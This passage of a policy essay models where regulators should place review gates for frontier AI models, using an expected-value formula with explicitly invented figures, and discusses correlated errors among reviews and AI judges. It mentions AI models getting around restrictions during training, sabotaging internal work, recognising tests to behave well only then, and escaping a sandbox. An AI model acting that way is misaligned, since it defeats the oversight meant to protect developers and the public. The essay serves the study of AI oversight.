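| Public misuse | Before public release | Capability tests and attacks on the finished safeguards |
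| Irreversible release | Before anyone can download the weights | Tests of a copy that experts have stripped of its refusals |

An extra check between pretraining and reinforcement learning would also come early enough to catch most harm that arises during training. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that staff can give a model powers that customers can't, such as the ability to launch training runs, so sabotage and research acceleration start with internal use.

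An earlier or later gate can be more valuable than the last one before a harm begins. An early review might be much cheaper, and a late one might still prevent most of a harm that has already started.

### Putting a value on a gate

A simple formula can compare the gates:

V = q·s·(H − C) − (1 − q)·f·C − R

V is the average value of reviewing one model. The chance that the model is dangerous is q, and the chance that the review detects the danger is s. H is the harm that stopping the model would still prevent, and C is the cost of stopping it. The chance of wrongly stopping a safe model is f, and R is the cost of the review.

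The formula adds up what a regulator gains by stopping dangerous models, then subtracts what it loses by stopping safe ones and by running the review. C covers only losses from the review onward, such as delays and missed sales. It excludes money the developer has already spent, because no decision can recover it, though that spending may still sway the reviewer, as Justice Douglas feared.

The figures below are invented. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for frontier AI as being at an early stage compared with other safety-critical industries. Researchers have begun to build models that break attacks into steps and use benchmark results to estimate how much AI helps with each step. They have built nine of these models for cyberattacks, but no gate has an agreed value of H.

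In this example, q is 5% and each review costs $0.05 billion. All the money is in billions of dollars.

| Assumption | Before training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of stopping (C) | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of wrongly stopping a safe model (f) | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of detecting danger (s), for misuse and sabotage | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Chance of detecting danger (s), for weight theft | 60% | 60% | 60% |
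| Preventable harm (H) from public misuse | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Preventable harm (H) from internal sabotage | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Preventable harm (H) from weight theft | 100 | 30 | 10 |

For public misuse at the release gate, the chance that a model is dangerous and the review catches it is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%. Stopping such a model prevents 98 of harm but loses 3, so the average gain is 0.04 × 95 = 3.80. Wrongly stopping safe models causes an average loss of 0.95 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.14. Subtracting that loss and 0.05 for the review gives the gate a value of 3.61. The same calculation gives the other values.

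| Risk | Before training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public misuse | 0.85 | 2.70 | 3.61 |
| Internal sabotage | 0.85 | 2.40 | 0.49 |
| Weight theft | 2.84 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Each risk is best reviewed at a different gate. For public misuse, that gate is public release, because outsiders can do almost nothing with a model before then and waiting gives the regulator a better test. For sabotage, it is internal deployment. Waiting until public release would improve that test too, but most of the damage would already be done. Theft is best reviewed before training, because inspectors can judge a data centre's security as well then as later.

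If a regulator puts all its reviews at one gate, the column totals are 4.54 before training, 5.70 before internal use and 4.12 before release. The middle gate has the highest total even though it is the best place for only one of the three risks. Reviewing each risk at its own best gate would bring the total to 8.85. These totals are based on the assumption that the three risks are separate and equally likely.

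### When the ranking changes

The best gate for sabotage depends on how much damage a model does during training. Agents at OpenAI had already got around their restrictions at that stage. If such behaviour caused so much harm during training that only 35 of the original 100 units were still preventable by the time of internal use, instead of 90, the value of the internal gate would fall from 2.40 to 0.75. The gate before training, at 0.85, would then be worth more. The ranking switches when H, the harm still preventable, drops below about 38 at the internal gate.

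The release gate's value against public misuse depends on how many dangerous models its review catches. If a rushed review caught only 60% of them instead of 80%, the gate would be worth 2.66, slightly less than the 2.70 for a review before internal use.

The gate before training is worth 0.85 in this example, but its decisions are no better than chance, because the review stops 20% of dangerous models and also 20% of safe ones. Cancelling one training run in five at random would be worth 0.90, because there would be no review to pay for. Similarly, Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if an attack works equally often on dangerous and acceptable models, it provides no evidence about which kind a model is, however often it works.

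A lottery comes out ahead because the invented figures give the average model a large expected harm and only a small loss from cancelling it. A 5% chance of 100 in harm averages 5, and cancelling a run loses only 0.5. On these figures, cancelling every run would be worth 4.5 per run, more than any gate in the table. But the 0.5 leaves out the benefits a safe model would have brought its users.

If we add 5 to the loss from stopping at each gate, to represent those forgone benefits, the value of reviewing for public misuse becomes −0.15 before training, 2.08 before internal deployment and 3.17 before public release. A review before training to forecast misuse would then do more harm than good. A security review at the same gate would still be worth 1.74, because reviewers can tell a poorly secured data centre from a well-secured one. The case for a gate before training is therefore much stronger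 if reviewers concentrate on what they can inspect.

### How strict should a reviewer be?

A stricter reviewer can usually catch more dangerous models but will also stop more safe ones. At the release gate, each extra percentage point of detection is worth about $48 million for public misuse, and each extra point of wrongful stops costs about $29 million, so each extra point of detection justifies up to 1.7 extra points of wrongful stops. For sabotage, most of which happens before release, the limit is only 0.3. A reviewer at this gate should therefore be stricter about misuse than about sabotage.

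Drug regulators also have to decide how much risk of a wrong approval to accept. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, compared the harm of approving a useless drug with the harm of rejecting a good one. Clinical trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. They calculated that regulators should accept a chance of 24 to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment, but only 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. A single pass mark for every kind of AI risk would probably be wrong too, because the harm from a mistaken approval or rejection differs from one risk to another.

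A strict gate doesn't help if its test can't detect the danger. Kaur considers a test in which a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. If a dangerous model gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts and an acceptable one does so once in 200, this result would lower the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 5% to about 0.4%. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result would lower it only to 3.9%.

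Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's illustration, one attempt at an attack that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts at the rarer harm rate. A regulator trying to raise s for rare catastrophes would do better to hire good red-teamers than to buy a longer benchmark.

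### Adding more gates

A dangerous model that passes one gate may fail at the next. If the three reviews miss 80%, 40% and 20% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 6.4%. If their mistakes overlap completely, the other two reviews also miss every dangerous model that the release review misses, so together they miss 20%. The earlier reviews would still catch some dangerous models sooner, but none that the release review misses.

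More gates also mean more chances to stop a safe model. *Human fallibility and economic organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) showed this for companies where two levels must approve a project. If each level independently approves a good project with probability p, the project goes ahead with probability p². Such companies accept fewer bad projects than companies where either level can approve a project alone, but they also reject more good ones.

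The next table applies the example's error rates to 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous.

| Result of three reviews | Independent mistakes | Fully overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed, out of 50 | About 3 | 10 |
| Safe models wrongly stopped, out of 950 | About 300 | 190 |

Independent reviews miss fewer dangerous models but wrongly stop nearly a third of the safe ones. A regulator could reduce the harm from these mistakes by letting a developer fix the problem and return to the same gate, or appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the first decision.

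Each additional gate also adds less value. For public misuse, the release gate alone is worth 3.61. Adding an independent review before internal use raises the total to 4.05, and adding another before training raises it only to 4.09. If the internal and release reviews made fully overlapping mistakes, the two together would still be worth about 3.61, because the burden of the extra review and the additional wrongful stops would roughly offset the benefit of catching some models earlier.

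### Do reviews share blind spots?

Safety engineers call the use of several imperfect barriers defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it to fighting an infectious disease with vaccines, masks and hand-washing. But this only helps if the barriers fail in different circumstances. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always coincide.

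Dung and Mai then compare seven methods of making AI safe against seven ways they could fail. Three of the cheapest methods, including the standard one of training a model on human ratings, share almost all their weaknesses. The comparison is theoretical and concerns training methods, but regulatory reviews could share weaknesses too. A model that recognises tests and behaves well during them might pass the reviews before both internal use and public release for the same reason.

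Nuclear engineers faced this difficulty when they began to rely on software. Reviewers of Britain's Sizewell B plant used two lines of argument about its emergency shutdown software. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) calculates how much confidence a second argument can add.

Suppose an argument gives 90% confidence in a claim if its assumptions are true, and there is a 90% chance that they are. If we cautiously give no credit to an argument whose assumptions are false, overall confidence is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A second argument of the same quality can still support the claim when the first one's assumptions are false. How much it raises confidence depends on how often both sets of assumptions are false together.

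| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence with two arguments |
|---|---|
| 1%, as if independent | 89.1% |
| 5%, partly overlapping | 85.5% |
| 10%, fully overlapping | 81%, the same as with one |

Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that full independence is realistic. If one assumption turns out to be false, the engineers may not understand the system well, which should reduce confidence in their other assumptions. By the same reasoning, if a test before internal use showed that a model had escaped its sandbox, the regulator should also reconsider the security case it accepted before training.

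### Nine judges with two votes

Some of the best measurements of shared mistakes come from AI models acting as judges. These measurements are relevant because reviewers will probably use AI to read transcripts, as Anthropic did.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions about the meaning of short texts to nine models from seven families. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the equivalent number of independent judges:

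9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges gave wrong answers on the same 51 questions, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never provide the equivalent of more than about 2.6 independent votes.

Using judges from different companies may not solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were 91 to 93% accurate at choosing the better of two answers. The models made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent. Their mistakes overlapped much less with those of smaller, weaker models. Adding five weaker judges to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges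 from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three best models alone, so the added independence has to be weighed against the lost accuracy.

These experiments used questions with known answers, so they don't show how much real safety reviews overlap. Comparing reviews in pairs wouldn't be enough to measure that overlap. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails together. For example, suppose three reviews each miss half of dangerous models, and the mistakes of any two are uncorrelated. The share of dangerous models that all three miss could still be a quarter or zero.

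A regulator is more likely to avoid shared blind spots if the gates use different kinds of evidence. Three rounds of the same questions could all fail for the same reason, but a mock theft, an inspection of the model's permissions and an attack on its public safeguards are unlikely to. The regulator could also ask outside experts to write a "risk case" that argues the model is dangerous, an idea in the *International AI Safety Report*. These experts would look for evidence that the developer had no reason to include.

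Extra reviews can also make people less careful. A reviewer with doubts may approve a model because another gate will follow, and later reviewers may assume that earlier ones checked the basics. After the September 11 attacks, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could increase the risks they were meant to reduce. *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* (Bunn) replied that such effects call for careful planning but don't show that extra guards bring no benefit. For AI, careful planning would mean making one reviewer responsible for each question.

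### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the developer stops a model whenever a review finds it dangerous, which may not happen if the reviewer has no veto. If a developer ignored half of the adverse findings before release, the gate's value against public misuse would fall from 3.61 to 1.78. Company policies can also be vague about stopping. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework only 10% for its commitment to pause development if it could not achieve the necessary safeguards.

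A single detection rate for each gate is also a simplification. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models the chance of detection as depending on the severity of the danger that testers are looking for. A review might catch 80% of models that can write a simple computer virus but far fewer of those that can plan a long attack. H is also an average, so a guaranteed loss of $100 billion counts the same as a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion.

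The formula includes only two outcomes of a review, stopping a model or letting it continue, but a review can also improve the model. Feakins and colleagues point out that a developer might change its training methods to limit a model's knowledge of biological weapons. An early review leaves more time for such changes, so the formula understates its value.

The prospect of a review can have the same effect, because a developer that expects inspectors may secure its data centre before they arrive. If every developer did so, the inspectors would find nothing wrong and the formula would give the review a negative value, even though it had prevented the thefts. A regulator that judged its gates by the number of models they stopped might abolish the most effective gate.

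The formula also adds everyone's gains and losses together, even though the developer pays most of the cost of stopping and the public would suffer most of the harm. If a developer expected to bear only 5% of the harm from public misuse, the release gate would be worth −$0.12 billion to the developer but $3.61 billion overall. A developer could therefore agree with every figure in the table and still have a financial reason to skip the review.
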